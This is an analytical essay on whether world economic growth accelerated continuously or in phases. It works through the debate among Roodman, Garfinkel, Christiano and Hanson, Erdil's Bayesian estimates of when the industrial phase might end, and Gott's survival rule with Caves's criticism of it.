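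Output can't become infinite, and Roodman considers three things the model omits that might prevent this. First, investment and invention take time to spread, but the equation treats them as instantaneous. Adding this delay alone would still let output become enormous. Second, people might change how much they invest as their circumstances change. Third, the economy depends on natural resources and a limited flow of energy. Roodman simulated an economy that accelerated until it exhausted its resources, after which output fell to zero.

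Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. In theory, too, growth almost always either speeds up or dies away if reinvested output can increase every input to production, including technology. Models produce constant growth only when economists assume that some input grows at a constant rate on its own. This theory can account for the earlier acceleration, but it leaves the steadiness of modern growth to be explained.

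That argument is a good reason to doubt that growth will simply continue at 2% or 3%, but the date of 2047 deserves much less weight. Johansen and Sornette regarded such a date as a sign of a coming change of regime, and population has already been through one, when its growth slowed as von Foerster's date approached.

### How good are the data?

Garfinkel objects that the figures for the distant past can't show continuous acceleration, because many are close to guesses. Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The uncertainty in HYDE, a widely used database of historical population and land use, is 25% either way for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

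The income estimates are no more reliable. In Maddison's figures, average world income fell slightly between 1 and 1000 CE, from $467 to $453, while De Long's method makes it rise from $404 to $494. De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by four to allow for new and better goods, but made no such allowance for earlier centuries.

Poor data undermine the phase account as well. Hanson's growth rate for foraging depends on two very old population figures, and Roodman found problems with both. The genetic evidence behind the first concerns the ancestors of people alive today, who may have been a small part of the population at the time. The second, half a million people, appears to be an arithmetic error. Multiplying the area by the population density given in the original article yields nearly ten million, and its author, Kenneth Weiss, accepted that there was probably an error.

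Garfinkel estimated B from population figures starting in 10,000 BCE, adding later observations one at a time. The estimate was not clearly above zero until the data extended to about 1750. Giving more weight to longer intervals produced a positive value, but only because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which includes the beginning of farming.

A positive B on the full data would not show that growth sped up continuously either. If population had stayed constant until 1700 and then grown at 2% a year, the same regression would find a positive scale effect, even though growth had changed only once. Garfinkel concludes that a one-off change around the industrial revolution fits the data at least as well as a long acceleration.

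Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's model, even though any B above 0 leads to infinity in finite time. The criticism is fair. For data up to 1700, Garfinkel's confidence interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value but includes both 0 (exponential growth) and values only slightly below Roodman's 0.55.

### Christiano's defence of continuous acceleration

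The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote the longest reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE were too unreliable to use, and one of his examples shows how much the case for acceleration depends on them. If population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000. The usual estimates, about four million people in 10,000 BCE and 300 million in 1 CE, give a factor of only 75, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of 100, which is close enough to 75 that the estimates would show no acceleration.

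Christiano did not think that losing these data favoured phases. Growth had seemed faster after 1 CE than before it, which supported continuous acceleration, but still slower than a hyperbolic curve predicts, which counted against it. Without these data, he argued, the question depends mostly on which account was more plausible to begin with and on the better data since 1500.

On the first point, Christiano preferred Roodman's equation because it is simpler. It has four adjustable numbers, one of which sets the size of the shocks, while Hanson's sum of exponentials has eight. A model with more adjustable numbers can fit a wider range of histories, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Christiano had also fitted curves to random series from models of continuous growth, and found that two exponentials joined together often fitted them well, so a history can look as if it had phases when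 it had none.

He applied the same reasoning to the archaeological evidence. Researchers have estimated past populations in several regions by counting dated remains such as charcoal and human bones. Many of their graphs show a burst of growth, often followed by a long period of little growth or decline. Garfinkel thought the bursts might mark the start of intensive farming. Christiano replied that the supposed turning points differ between regions, and that people who change their way of life also change what they leave behind. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that these data cannot distinguish the two accounts at all.

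Christiano's other main argument was that three exponentials are a terrible fit to the data after 1500. The growth rate rose over several centuries, whereas a simple switch would have made it jump from one steady level to another. Garfinkel answered that a change of phase could take a few centuries and need not look like one exponential overtaking another. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised population in Europe and China during this period, and that increase had little to do with any long-run trend.

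That answer saves the phase account, but if a transition can last three centuries and take any shape, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the account. Christiano said that adding such details moved him towards a much vaguer view, that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so again soon.

Garfinkel's better evidence is historical. Unlike foragers, farmers could accumulate draft animals and cleared land. Before coal, almost all energy came from plants, animals, wind and water, which limited how much each person could use. Modern countries also show that a single obstacle can hold down growth for decades. South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, and population size doesn't explain the difference.

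The case of China is harder to judge. Most economic historians think it was nowhere near an industrial revolution in 1800. Its population had soared, but by one set of estimates its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano replied that a few centuries are a short time in Roodman's equation, where random shocks can shift events by around 500 years. Even if China had needed another 500 years, that would not be strong evidence against the equation. But because the equation allows shifts that large, it is a poor guide to when anything will happen.

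The economic historian Anton Howes suggested how an abrupt change in one industry can still look gradual in GWP. Every new technology has a limited effect, which fades as the last users adopt it. When such improvements come close together, their sum looks like steady or accelerating growth. A major advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have shown in total output, because most of the economy was farming.

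### When did British growth begin?

A change of phase should be easiest to see in Britain, which industrialized first and has better early records than most countries. The Metaculus essay estimates the length of the industrial phase from the two earlier phases. In an exchange about the essay, a defender of continuous acceleration cited figures showing that British output grew by an average of about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and about 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century. Growth was closer to 1% around 1781, and it passed 3% later in the twentieth century.

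At 0.6% a year, output doubles in about 116 years. That is far too fast for the farming phase, in which Hanson's doubling time was about 900 years, and far too slow for the industrial phase. The essay's author first guessed that the transition ran from the early seventeenth century to the end of the Napoleonic Wars, but later conceded that the figures fit a smoother model better, such as hyperbolic growth, and that the evidence was less clear than the essay had assumed. The English Civil War might explain the break in British income per person around 1650, which had seemed to support a sudden change. The author still preferred the phase model for forecasting the next acceleration.

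The comparison with 900 years is a little unfair, because it sets one successful country against a world average. Farming societies had booms too. The estimates Kremer used show China's population doubling between 1000 and 1200, which is growth of 0.35% a year. Some of Britain's early growth was also a recovery from the Black Death.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson separate that recovery from lasting progress in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025). They estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870, allowing for plagues that raised wages by reducing the number of workers. Productivity did not grow before 1600, then rose slowly until about 1810 and faster after that. Three and a half centuries without progress are hard to reconcile with continuous acceleration, at least within England. But the growth doesn't look like a single abrupt change either, because it began almost two centuries before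 the usual date of the industrial revolution and came in at least two steps.

World population may show a similar mixture of continuous acceleration and a sharp break at the start of the industrial era. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE and accelerating growth after that. Around 1693, population moved to a second curve, on which it grew about four times as fast as on the first at the same population size. It followed this second curve, a hyperbola, until about 2000, then fell below it. The results before 1700 are weaker because they use HYDE's figures. Roodman avoided these figures because they seem to fill the gaps between older estimates without adding new evidence.

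Most plausibly, growth accelerated over several centuries before 1900, and something also changed in north-western Europe after about 1600. We can't tell whether this was one more step in an acceleration that began with farming, because that depends on growth before 1500, and the evidence for that period is inadequate.

### What each account implies for this century

If the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, growth could accelerate again within a few doublings of output. On a curve with B = 0.55, output would become infinite in about 3.2 times the time it takes to double next. Christiano concludes more loosely from the same idea that each doubling of output brings a significant chance of faster growth. He adds that several decades of slowing growth should now raise the estimated chance of stagnation. Growth would return to the curve only if something restored the link between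 a larger economy and faster growth, which population growth no longer provides.

If growth came in phases, a large acceleration this century is also possible, because the growth rate has jumped twice before and may jump again. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that his case for taking explosive growth seriously would still hold in that scenario, though it would be somewhat weaker. It would be weaker because past growth would no longer be an example of the feedback between ideas, output and population that he expects AI to revive.

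Garfinkel, who leans towards phases, thinks there is less reason to expect an explosion than the hyperbolic curve suggests. He still says that two past jumps would naturally lead to a probability above 50% of at least one more. That figure has no deadline, so turning it into a probability of a jump by 2100 requires some idea of how long phases last.

If growth came in phases, the economy's roughly nine doublings during foraging and seven or eight during farming are two observations of how much an economy grows before its way of growing changes, and they could help estimate when the industrial phase will end. If growth sped up continuously, the start of the industrial phase is an arbitrary point, so counting the doublings since then doesn't help predict what comes next.

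## What do past phase lengths say about how much longer this one will last?

If growth did come in phases, the lengths of the earlier ones suggest a 14% to 20% chance that the industrial phase will end by 2100, and about an even chance that it will last at least 11 more doublings. These figures come from a short calculation in researcher Ege Erdil's Metaculus essay. With only two past phases to learn from, the results depend as much on the assumptions as on the data, and different assumptions put the chance of the phase ending by 2100 anywhere from 5% to 60%.

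### The inputs

Erdil measures the length of each phase in doublings of the economy, taking 8.9 for foraging and 7.5 for farming from Hanson's fits and counting about 10 so far for industry.

The first figure comes from Hanson's CES model and the second from the sum-of-exponentials model. Using the same model for both would change the results by a fraction of a percentage point.

### A constant but unknown chance of ending

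Erdil's preferred model assumes that a phase is equally likely to end in any doubling, however many it has already lasted. If λ is the rate at which phases end, per doubling, the chance that a phase lasts more than d doublings is

P(D > d) = e^(−λd)

This is the exponential distribution. With λ = 0.1, the average phase lasts 10 doublings, and 37% of phases last longer than that. The lifetimes of radioactive atoms follow the same distribution, so an atom that has existed for a million years is no more likely to decay in the next minute than one that formed yesterday.

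Since nobody knows λ, Erdil starts with a prior that favours no particular value, the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/λ. It makes λ as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. It also gives the same answer whether one describes phases by their chance of ending per doubling or by their average length. Its total weight is infinite, so it is not a true probability distribution, but updating it on a single completed phase produces one.

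### Updating on three phases

The update is easy to do by hand because every step produces a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(k−1)·e^(−rλ)

Here k is the shape and r the rate parameter. The Jeffreys prior corresponds to k = 0 and r = 0.

The probability density for a phase ending after d doublings is λ·e^(−λd). Multiplying the prior by this density adds 1 to k and d to r. After foraging and farming, k is therefore 2 and r is 8.9 + 7.5 = 16.4.

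The industrial phase has not ended, so we know only that it has lasted at least 10 doublings. The probability of that is e^(−10λ), so updating on it adds 10 to r and leaves k unchanged. Dorsch's *The Lindy Effect* applies the same rule to anything that has survived for a known time. The final distribution has shape k = 2 and rate parameter r = 26.4. Its mean, k/r, is the estimated chance of ending per doubling, which has fallen from about 12% (2/16.4) to 7.6% (2/26.4).

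To get a forecast, one averages the chance of surviving x more doublings over all values of λ, weighted by how probable each now is:

P(lasts more than x further doublings) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λx) · 26.4² · λ · e^(−26.4λ) dλ = (26.4/(26.4 + x))²

The chance that the phase ends within x further doublings is therefore

P(ends within x) = 1 − (26.4/(26.4 + x))²

The formula gives 13.6% for two doublings. Erdil, who simulated the model instead of solving it, reports about 14%. Without the update for the 10 doublings so far, the formula would use 16.4 instead of 26.4 and give 21%.

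The table compares the formula with two alternatives from the essay. The figures for 2100 assume 2.1 further doublings at 2% growth and 3.2 at 3%.

| Model | Ends within 2 doublings | Ends by 2100 at 2% growth | Ends by 2100 at 3% growth | Median further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, unknown rate | 14% | 14% | 20% | 10.9 |
| Fixed 10% per doubling | 18–19% | 19–20% | 27–29% | about 7 |
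| Pareto (heavy-tailed) | 5% | 5% | 7% | about 175 |

The median in the first row is 26.4 × (√2 − 1), or 10.9 doublings. Those doublings would take about 256 years at 3% growth, which puts the median end date in the 2280s, with a world economy about 2,000 times its present size. At 2% growth, the date would be around 2410. The model gives a 10% chance that the phase ends within 1.4 doublings and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 57.

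### The 10% rule

Erdil also offers a simpler estimate, that the industrial era has a constant chance of around 10% of ending per doubling. The median is then about 7 further doublings, and if growth is 3%, the chance that the era ends by 2100 is about 28%. The ranges in the table depend on whether the 10% applies once per doubling or continuously.

The essay calls the 10% a maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed history most probable, but does not show how Erdil reached it. For the exponential model, that estimate is the number of completed phases divided by the total number of doublings observed, which is 2/26.4, or 7.6%. Leaving out the industrial phase would give 12%.

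One way to get closer to 10% is to count the unfinished phase as if it had just ended. Sornette and Knopoff do this in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake* to estimate the average gap between earthquakes. They add the time since the last earthquake to the past gaps, then divide by the number of gaps, including the current one. For growth phases, this gives an average of 26.4/3, or 8.8 doublings, and a rate of 11% per doubling. This overstates the rate because it counts an ending that hasn't happened.

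The rule gives higher probabilities than the full calculation mainly because it uses a rate of 10% rather than 7.6%. At 3% growth, a fixed rate of 7.6% would give a probability of about 22% by 2100, close to the 20% from the full calculation. Erdil calls even the constant-rate assumption "rather optimistic", meaning that it puts the transition early.

### How much the prior matters

The choice of prior makes a similar difference. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated how likely a long run of identical results was to end by treating every possible chance of ending as equally likely. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that the same approach works for a rate in continuous time. For growth phases, a flat prior on λ gives a gamma distribution with shape 3 instead of 2. This raises the chance of an end by 2100 at 3% growth to 29% and lowers the median to 6.9 doublings.

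A flat prior on the average length of a phase does the opposite, lowering the shape to 1 and the chance by 2100 to 11%, and raising the median to 26.4 doublings. Neither flat prior is neutral, because the one on λ favours short phases and the one on average length favours long ones. The Jeffreys prior avoids the choice between them, which is a reason to prefer it but not evidence about how long phases last.

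We can get a similar answer without using the earlier phases. Ord describes a method from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who assumed that we are observing a thing at a random moment in its life. If its age is t, the chance that it ends within a further time x is x/(t + x). For a phase that has lasted 10 doublings, this gives a median of 10 more doublings and a 24% chance of ending by 2100 at 3% growth. The foraging and farming phases therefore add little to what the age of the present phase suggests.

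Gott tested the method on 44 Broadway plays, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within his 95% range. But Ord shows that guessing a thing will last as long as it already has is too high half the time and too low half the time for any population observed throughout its life. This is true even for people, although the guess is very inaccurate for them. Ord therefore treats it as a starting point for cases with little other information.

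### The heavy-tailed version

Erdil's other model uses a Pareto distribution, which makes very long phases much more likely. It applies to the number of doublings plus one, so that

P(D > d) = (d + 1)^(−α)

The calculation is almost the same because the logarithm of D + 1 has an exponential distribution with rate α. The two completed phases contribute ln 9.9 + ln 8.5 = 4.43, and the present one adds ln 11 = 2.40, for a total of 6.83. The chance of ending within x further doublings is

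P(ends within x) = 1 − (6.83/(6.83 + ln((11 + x)/11)))²

This comes to 5% for 2.1 doublings and 7% for 3.2. The figures are low because the model assumes that a phase becomes less likely to end as it gets longer, even when α is known. After 10 doublings, the estimated chance of the phase ending is about 2.7% per doubling, compared with 7.6% in the exponential model.

Erdil prefers the exponential because the Pareto model gives too much probability to absurdly long phases. The number of doublings is the logarithm of output growth, so a heavy tail in doublings implies a much heavier tail in output. At the model's median of 175 further doublings, output would have grown by a factor of about 5 × 10^52, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Erdil's example is the model's 25% chance that the phase lasts for more than 9,000 doublings. Ord likewise warns that averages from very heavy-tailed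 distributions depend on extreme cases far outside the data, and that some unmodelled limit may rule those cases out.

This is a good objection to the far tail, but it does not settle the chance of an end by 2100. Suppose physical limits allow at most 100 more doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10^30. If the limit stops phases that would have lasted longer, the chance of an end by 2100 at 3% growth is still 7%, because the limit affects only what happens much later. If we instead discard every outcome beyond the limit and rescale the remaining probabilities, the chance rises to 16%, not far below the exponential model's figure.

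The exponential model has a milder version of the same problem. Very long phases are extremely rare for any fixed λ, but averaging over the possible values of λ makes them less rare. The model gives about a 4% chance of more than 100 further doublings. Discarding those cases would raise its figure for 2100 only from 20% to 21%.

A stronger reason to prefer the exponential is that nothing in the phase account suggests a larger economy is less likely to find a new way of growing. If more people make more attempts, as Hanson suggests, a larger economy should be more likely to find one.

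### Is the industrial phase overdue?

The industrial phase has lasted 10 doublings, more than either earlier phase, which is why Hanson called a transition overdue in IEEE Spectrum and again in *Flexible Law Wins*, a post on his blog. But Erdil calculates that having lasted this long makes the phase less likely to end soon. In that calculation, the chance that it ends within the next 3.2 doublings is 20%, but would be 30% without the update for the 10 doublings so far.

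This is because a phase's survival is evidence of how durable it is. Suppose a phase is equally likely to be fragile, lasting 5 doublings on average, or durable, lasting 20 on average. A fragile phase has a 14% chance of lasting at least 10 doublings, and a durable one has a 61% chance. A phase that has lasted 10 doublings is therefore about 82% likely to be durable. Its estimated chance of ending in the next doubling has fallen from 11.5% at the start to 7.3%, although neither kind of phase becomes more stable with age.

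Ord makes the same point with a radioactive substance of unknown half-life. The longer an atom survives, the longer we should expect it to keep surviving, only because we have learned more about the substance, not because the atom has changed. For growth phases, survival so far changes our estimate a lot because we know so little else about them. For a human life it would change our estimate very little, since records of millions of deaths already show how the risk of dying changes with age.

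Calling an event "overdue" makes sense when waiting times cluster around a typical value. If trains come every ten minutes and the last one left nine minutes ago, the next should arrive soon. Sornette and Knopoff worked out when this reasoning holds for earthquakes. If long gaps become rare faster than in an exponential distribution, the expected remaining time until the next earthquake is shorter after a long enough wait. If they become rare more slowly, the expected remaining time is longer after a long wait. With an exponential distribution, the time already waited makes no difference if the average gap is known. If the average has to be estimated from past gaps, a longer wait raises the estimate.

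The foraging and farming phases were quite close in length, which may suggest that the lengths of growth phases cluster. Two random draws from an exponential distribution would be at least this close, relative to their total, only about 9% of the time. This closeness doesn't affect the result of Erdil's preferred model, because its formula uses only the sum of the two lengths.

A bell curve takes the resemblance into account. The two lengths have a mean of 8.2 and a standard deviation of 0.99. If those were the true values, a phase would have less than a 4% chance of lasting 10 doublings, and one that had done so would almost certainly end within the next two. But two observations can't establish either value so precisely. With a standard uninformative prior for both, the chance that a phase lasts more than d doublings is

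P(D > d) = 1/2 − (1/π)·arctan((d − 8.2)/1.21)

On this model, the current phase is overdue to end. Dividing the result for d = 13.2 by the result for d = 10 gives a 40% chance that a phase which has reached 10 doublings lasts at least 3.2 more, so the chance that this one ends by 2100 is 60% at 3% growth. At 2% growth, that chance is 49%.

The bell curve probably relies too heavily on one coincidence, since its spread comes entirely from the 1.4-doubling difference between foraging and farming. The present phase has also already lasted more doublings than either, which had only a 19% chance under the bell curve and 39% under the exponential model. Still, the similarity in the lengths of foraging and farming deserves some weight. If the bell curve gets a quarter of the weight today and the exponential model gets the rest, the chance that the present phase ends by 2100 is about 30% with 3%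 growth.

Clustering need not have such a large effect. Ord shows that even if something becomes steadily more likely to fail, a longer past can still imply a longer future when the overall level of risk is uncertain enough. Erdil also tried a gamma distribution for phase lengths, which allows for clustering without assuming it, and got a slightly later transition than with the exponential distribution.

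The claim that the phase is overdue also depends on counting 10 doublings so far. If we date the industrial phase from 1900 instead, it has had fewer doublings than either earlier phase. Erdil's formula is much less sensitive to the count. With six doublings so far instead of 10, the chance that the phase ends by 2100 at 3% growth would be 23% instead of 20%.

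## How far can two past phases be trusted as a guide?

Erdil's estimate depends much more on measuring phases in doublings than on which phases it includes. If we keep doublings but change the list of phases, the chance that the industrial phase ends by 2100 stays between about 10% and 30%. If we measure in years instead, the same formula gives less than 0.01%.

### Changing one choice at a time

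For any list of phases, Erdil's formula becomes:

P(ends by 2100) = 1 − (r/(r + x))^k

Here k is the number of completed phases, r is the combined length of all phases so far, including the unfinished one, and x is how much longer the present phase would have to last to reach 2100 (3.2 doublings at 3% growth, or 2.1 at 2%).

| Choice changed | Completed phases | Combined length so far | Ends by 2100 at 3% growth | Ends by 2100 at 2% growth |
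|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Erdil's model) | 2 | 26.4 doublings | 20% | 14% |
| Years instead of doublings | 2 | 2,006,800 years | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| Total output instead of doublings | 2 | 25 trillion person-years | 99% | 97% |
| Only one earlier phase used | 1 | 17.5 or 18.9 doublings | 14–15% | 10–11% |
| Foraging cut to its last 200,000 years | 2 | 18.4 doublings | 27% | 20% |
| Brain growth added | 3 | 42.4 doublings | 19% | 14% |
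| Early industry as its own phase | 3 | 25.7 doublings | 29% | 21% |
| Gott's rule, no earlier phases | none | 200 years | 27% | 27% |

When x is small compared with r, the result is close to k·x/r, which is the past rate of endings (k/r) multiplied by the length still to come (x). Measured in years, foraging makes up 99.7% of the total, so the rate is about one ending per million years and the result for the next 74 years is close to zero. Even if foraging lasted only 200,000 years, the result would be 0.07%. Measured in doublings, foraging makes up only a third of the total, and the growth expected by 2100 equals about an eighth of all the doublings so far, so the result is much larger.

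Measuring phases by their total output can push the estimate just as far the other way. This unit is reasonable if the chance of finding a new way to grow depends on how much people produce. Hanson's doubling times imply roughly 1.4 trillion person-years of subsistence output for foraging, 0.9 trillion for farming and 22 trillion for industry so far. At 3% growth, the years to 2100 would add about 200 trillion more, so the formula would make a transition almost certain.

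### Is there a good reason to count doublings?

The three phases give some support to measuring a phase's length in doublings rather than in years or total output. If every phase had the same chance of ending each year, two phases as unequal as two million and 6,600 years would occur less than 1% of the time. Measured in total output, and judging by foraging and farming, a phase would have less than a 1% chance of producing as much as industry already has. Measured in doublings, the present phase had a 39% chance of lasting this long.

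The match between the two earlier phases is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hanson chose to measure them in doublings after noticing that this made them look alike. Anyone who tries enough units, such as years, energy use or people born, has a fair chance of finding one in which two numbers agree. A third completed phase would be a proper test, but the industrial phase hasn't ended.

Doublings also make intuitive sense as a measure of change. A society that doubles its output usually has to clear new land, adopt new tools or organise work differently, whether the doubling takes 900 years or 20. A phase might therefore end when people have exhausted what one way of living allows, which would explain why foraging and farming each had a similar number of doublings despite their very different durations.

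We lack an explanation for why each phase should last a similar number of doublings. If each transition requires an economy of a certain size, as Hanson suggests, successive thresholds could still be three doublings apart or thirty. If the number of chances to discover a new way of growing is instead proportional to the size of the economy, then the calculation in total output applies, but it fits the industrial phase badly.

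A constant chance of transition per doubling assumes instead that the yearly chance rises in proportion to the growth rate and does not depend on the size of the economy within a phase. The yearly chance would then have been about 250 times higher under farming than under foraging. Fast-growing societies may well experiment more, but that is no reason to expect the chance to rise in exact proportion to growth. Doublings are therefore the best available unit mainly because the alternatives fit worse.

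### Which phases belong in the sample?

Hanson included brain growth because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until a land animal with hands and a large enough brain had evolved. Adding it hardly changes the forecast, because it contributes one ending and 16 doublings, close to the 13 doublings per ending in Erdil's data.

Brain growth is less clearly the same kind of thing as economic growth. Erdil suggested that the origin of life, the appearance of many animal groups about 500 million years ago and the emergence of general intelligence might be earlier transitions, but left them out because little is known about them. Erdil also warned that a series of transitions may involve different quantities. For example, as aluminium vapour cools, it turns to liquid, then to solid, and near absolute zero it becomes a superconductor. The last change affects how the metal conducts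 electricity, and the intervals between the earlier changes would be a poor guide to when it happens.

Dividing the same history more finely has a larger effect. Counting Hanson's unnamed phase, from 1730 to 1903, adds one more phase that ended but almost no doublings, so the estimated chance that the industrial era ends by 2100 rises from 20% to 29%. Adding the doublings since 2000 lowers it only to 28%.

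History could also be divided into phases differently. Hanson mentions economists who modelled the rise of cities as a change from one growth rate to another, and others who modelled computers or the internet similarly. Hanson's fit also leaves fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years unexplained, and another analyst might count some of them as phases. With 26.4 doublings in total, three past endings give a 29% chance of another ending by 2100, and four give 36%.

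But these higher figures refer to a smaller event. The speed-up that ended the unnamed phase was only 4-fold. Another like it would raise growth from 3% to about 12% a year, well short of explosive growth. If smaller transitions in the past are counted, the next one may also be small.

A different problem with the foraging phase is that nobody knows what start date to use. Erdil notes that it might go back only 200,000 years instead of two million. If population still grew from about ten thousand to four million in that time, the phase would have the same number of doublings, with a shorter doubling time. But if we keep Hanson's growth rate and discard the first 1.8 million years, foraging contains less than one doubling. The chance that the industrial era ends by 2100 then rises to 27%, and foraging and farming no longer have a similar number of doublings.

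So the uncertainty about foraging weakens the argument for doublings more than it affects the forecast. The forecast is 15% without foraging and 14% without farming.

### Gott's rule

If the earlier phases seem too doubtful to use, Gott's rule requires only the age of the present one. Gott published the rule in *Nature* in 1993, but *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, by the physicist Carlton Caves, quotes an account that he thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. Gott reasoned that there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the wall in the middle half of its life. If so, it would last for another third to three times its current age, or between two years and eight months and 24 years. The wall came down 20 years later, within that range.

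If we observe a thing at a random moment, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The future is more than Y times as long as the past whenever that fraction is below 1/(1 + Y), so

P(future > Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y)

The rule's 95% range for a phase's remaining length is 1/39 to 39 times its past length. A 200-year-old industrial phase would therefore last between 5 and 7,800 more years. To last beyond 2100, it must continue for at least 74 more years, or 0.37 times its past length. The probability of that is 1/1.37, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that the phase ends by then. Dating the phase from 1700 lowers that chance to 18%, and dating it from 1900 raises it to 37%.

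Measuring in years instead of doublings changes the result only from 24% to 27%, a much smaller difference than in Erdil's calculation. The rule uses only the present phase, in which doublings have taken roughly similar lengths of time, so it does not require comparing a foraging doubling with an industrial one.

Gott has tested the rule not only on Broadway plays but also on the 313 heads of state and government in office on the day the Nature article appeared (Gott 2007, *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*). The 95% range was right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided.

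### The main criticism of Gott's rule

Caves accepts that the rule works for a large sample chosen without regard to age, but denies that this justifies a forecast for one thing whose age we know. To make the point, in 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and picked the six that were over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would die sooner, giving Gott two-to-one odds. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

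Gott replied that the oldest dogs were special by definition and that the rule should apply to a random dog or to all 24. He expected the 95% range to be right for at least 22 of the 24. Caves thinks this concedes his point, because it means the rule is reliable for a sample but not for a particular dog whose age is known.

The mathematics in Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows why. Let S(t) be the probability, judged before learning a thing's age, that it lasts at least t years. Once we know that its age is t, the chance that it lasts another Y × t years is

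S((1 + Y)t) / S(t)

The formula no longer assumes a random moment. Learning the age rules out shorter lifetimes and leaves the relative probabilities of longer ones unchanged. The formula matches Gott's rule only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means that the probability of a total lifetime T falls as 1/T². Caves concludes that the rule is the best bet only when we can't identify a relevant time scale. We can identify one for dogs, since we know how long they usually live.

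The philosophers Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend a more modest version. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been erupting for minutes and another for years. It seems reasonable to expect the second to keep erupting longer. Monton and Kierland agree that Gott's exact numbers don't apply where we have better information, as we do for marriages, but argue that a longer past often still implies a longer future.

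Longer-lasting things are more likely to be in progress when somebody looks. Caves corrects for this, which cancels the effect of looking at a random moment. Monton and Kierland also object that Caves's prior may already refer to things that exist now, in which case correcting again would be a mistake.

The disagreement greatly changes the estimate for a 200-year-old growth phase. Suppose the prior falls as 1/T and allows no phase to exceed two million years. The chance of an end by 2100 is then 27% on Monton and Kierland's reading, matching Gott's figure, but only 3.4% if the prior instead describes all phases, as Caves assumes. Neither figure comes from evidence about growth phases, so the 27% in the table is a weak check on Erdil's result.

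Caves's criticism mostly doesn't apply to Erdil's own calculation, because the calculation doesn't assume that we live at a random moment. It starts from a distribution of total lengths and rules out those below 10 doublings, as Caves recommends. Gott's rule is a special case of the same model. If we give every rate of ending equal weight and ignore the earlier phases, we get the 1/T² prior and therefore Gott's rule.

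It is harder to say whether growth phases have an identifiable typical length. If they usually last around eight doublings, we should use that information instead of Gott's rule. If we reject the earlier phases as meaningless, Gott's rule is a reasonable fallback. The choice makes little difference to the chance that the industrial era ends by 2100, which is 20% with the earlier phases and 24% to 27% without them.

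Gott agrees that records of earlier cases can improve a forecast. His example is Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the Nature article appeared. Gott's rule predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The records of earlier presidents gave a range of 72 to 4,295 days, and constitutional rules combined with past rates of death, resignation and re-election gave 226 to 2,796. Clinton served another 2,795 days.

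Knowing about two past growth phases improves a forecast of how long the industrial era will last, but much less than knowing about two centuries of presidents improves a forecast of how long the current one will stay in office. Gott's rule, which uses only the industrial era's 10 economic doublings so far, gives a 95% range of 0.26 to 390 further doublings. Erdil's model, which also uses the foraging and farming phases, narrows that range to 0.34 to 141.

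### Does it matter when we ask?

Someone invited to a wedding should not use Gott's rule to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come to see its beginning. Monton and Kierland illustrate the general problem with the example of a tour bus that takes visitors to watch a geyser start erupting. When the bus leaves a few minutes later, the visitors have learned nothing about how long the eruption will last, since they would have seen those minutes whether it was going to be long or short.

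Something similar may affect the industrial phase. People could hardly have asked how many times world output had doubled before there were economists and statistics, and those exist because the phase had already lasted a while. If people could ask only after eight doublings, the phase's survival through those eight is little evidence of how durable phases are. Only the last two doublings would then count as evidence, and Erdil's formula would give 27% at 3% growth. Ignoring the survival evidence altogether gives 30%, so this effect can raise the estimate by at most ten percentage points.

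Interest in AI raises a related worry, that people may be asking about the end of the phase now because it is close. Monton and Kierland argue that observing an unusual moment in a process doesn't affect an estimate of how long it will last if we don't know when such moments tend to occur. Their example is a geyser that shoots purple liquid once in each eruption. A visitor who arrives as the purple liquid appears learns nothing from it about how much of the eruption is left. Similarly, excitement about AI can't change an estimate based on phase lengths, since neither earlier phase shows when such excitement occurs, but what AI systems can do is separate evidence.

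### Should anyone extrapolate from so little history?

In a forum comment on Erdil's essay, Brian Holtz objected that it relied on just two transitions in all of human history (*All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*). He suspected that calling them "phase shifts" encouraged people to assume a simple underlying law, and he saw no reason to expect a third. Erdil replied that nobody can assume present growth will continue forever either, and that any forecast of economic transitions needs some model.

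The reply is right that someone who expects 2% growth until 2100 is also extrapolating, and from a shorter stretch of history. But needing some model to forecast growth is not evidence for this one, and the reply does not answer Holtz's question about a third transition.

Another reader asked why the essay assumed separate phases, since a smooth curve fitted to the same data would give a transition around mid-century. Because the date depended so much on the model, the reader thought the outside view should carry little weight. Erdil answered that the evidence for phases came more from general history than from one data series. Along with faster growth, industrialization brought falling birth rates, urbanization and less authoritarian government. These changes suggest that something important happened, but not that such events come after a regular number of doublings.

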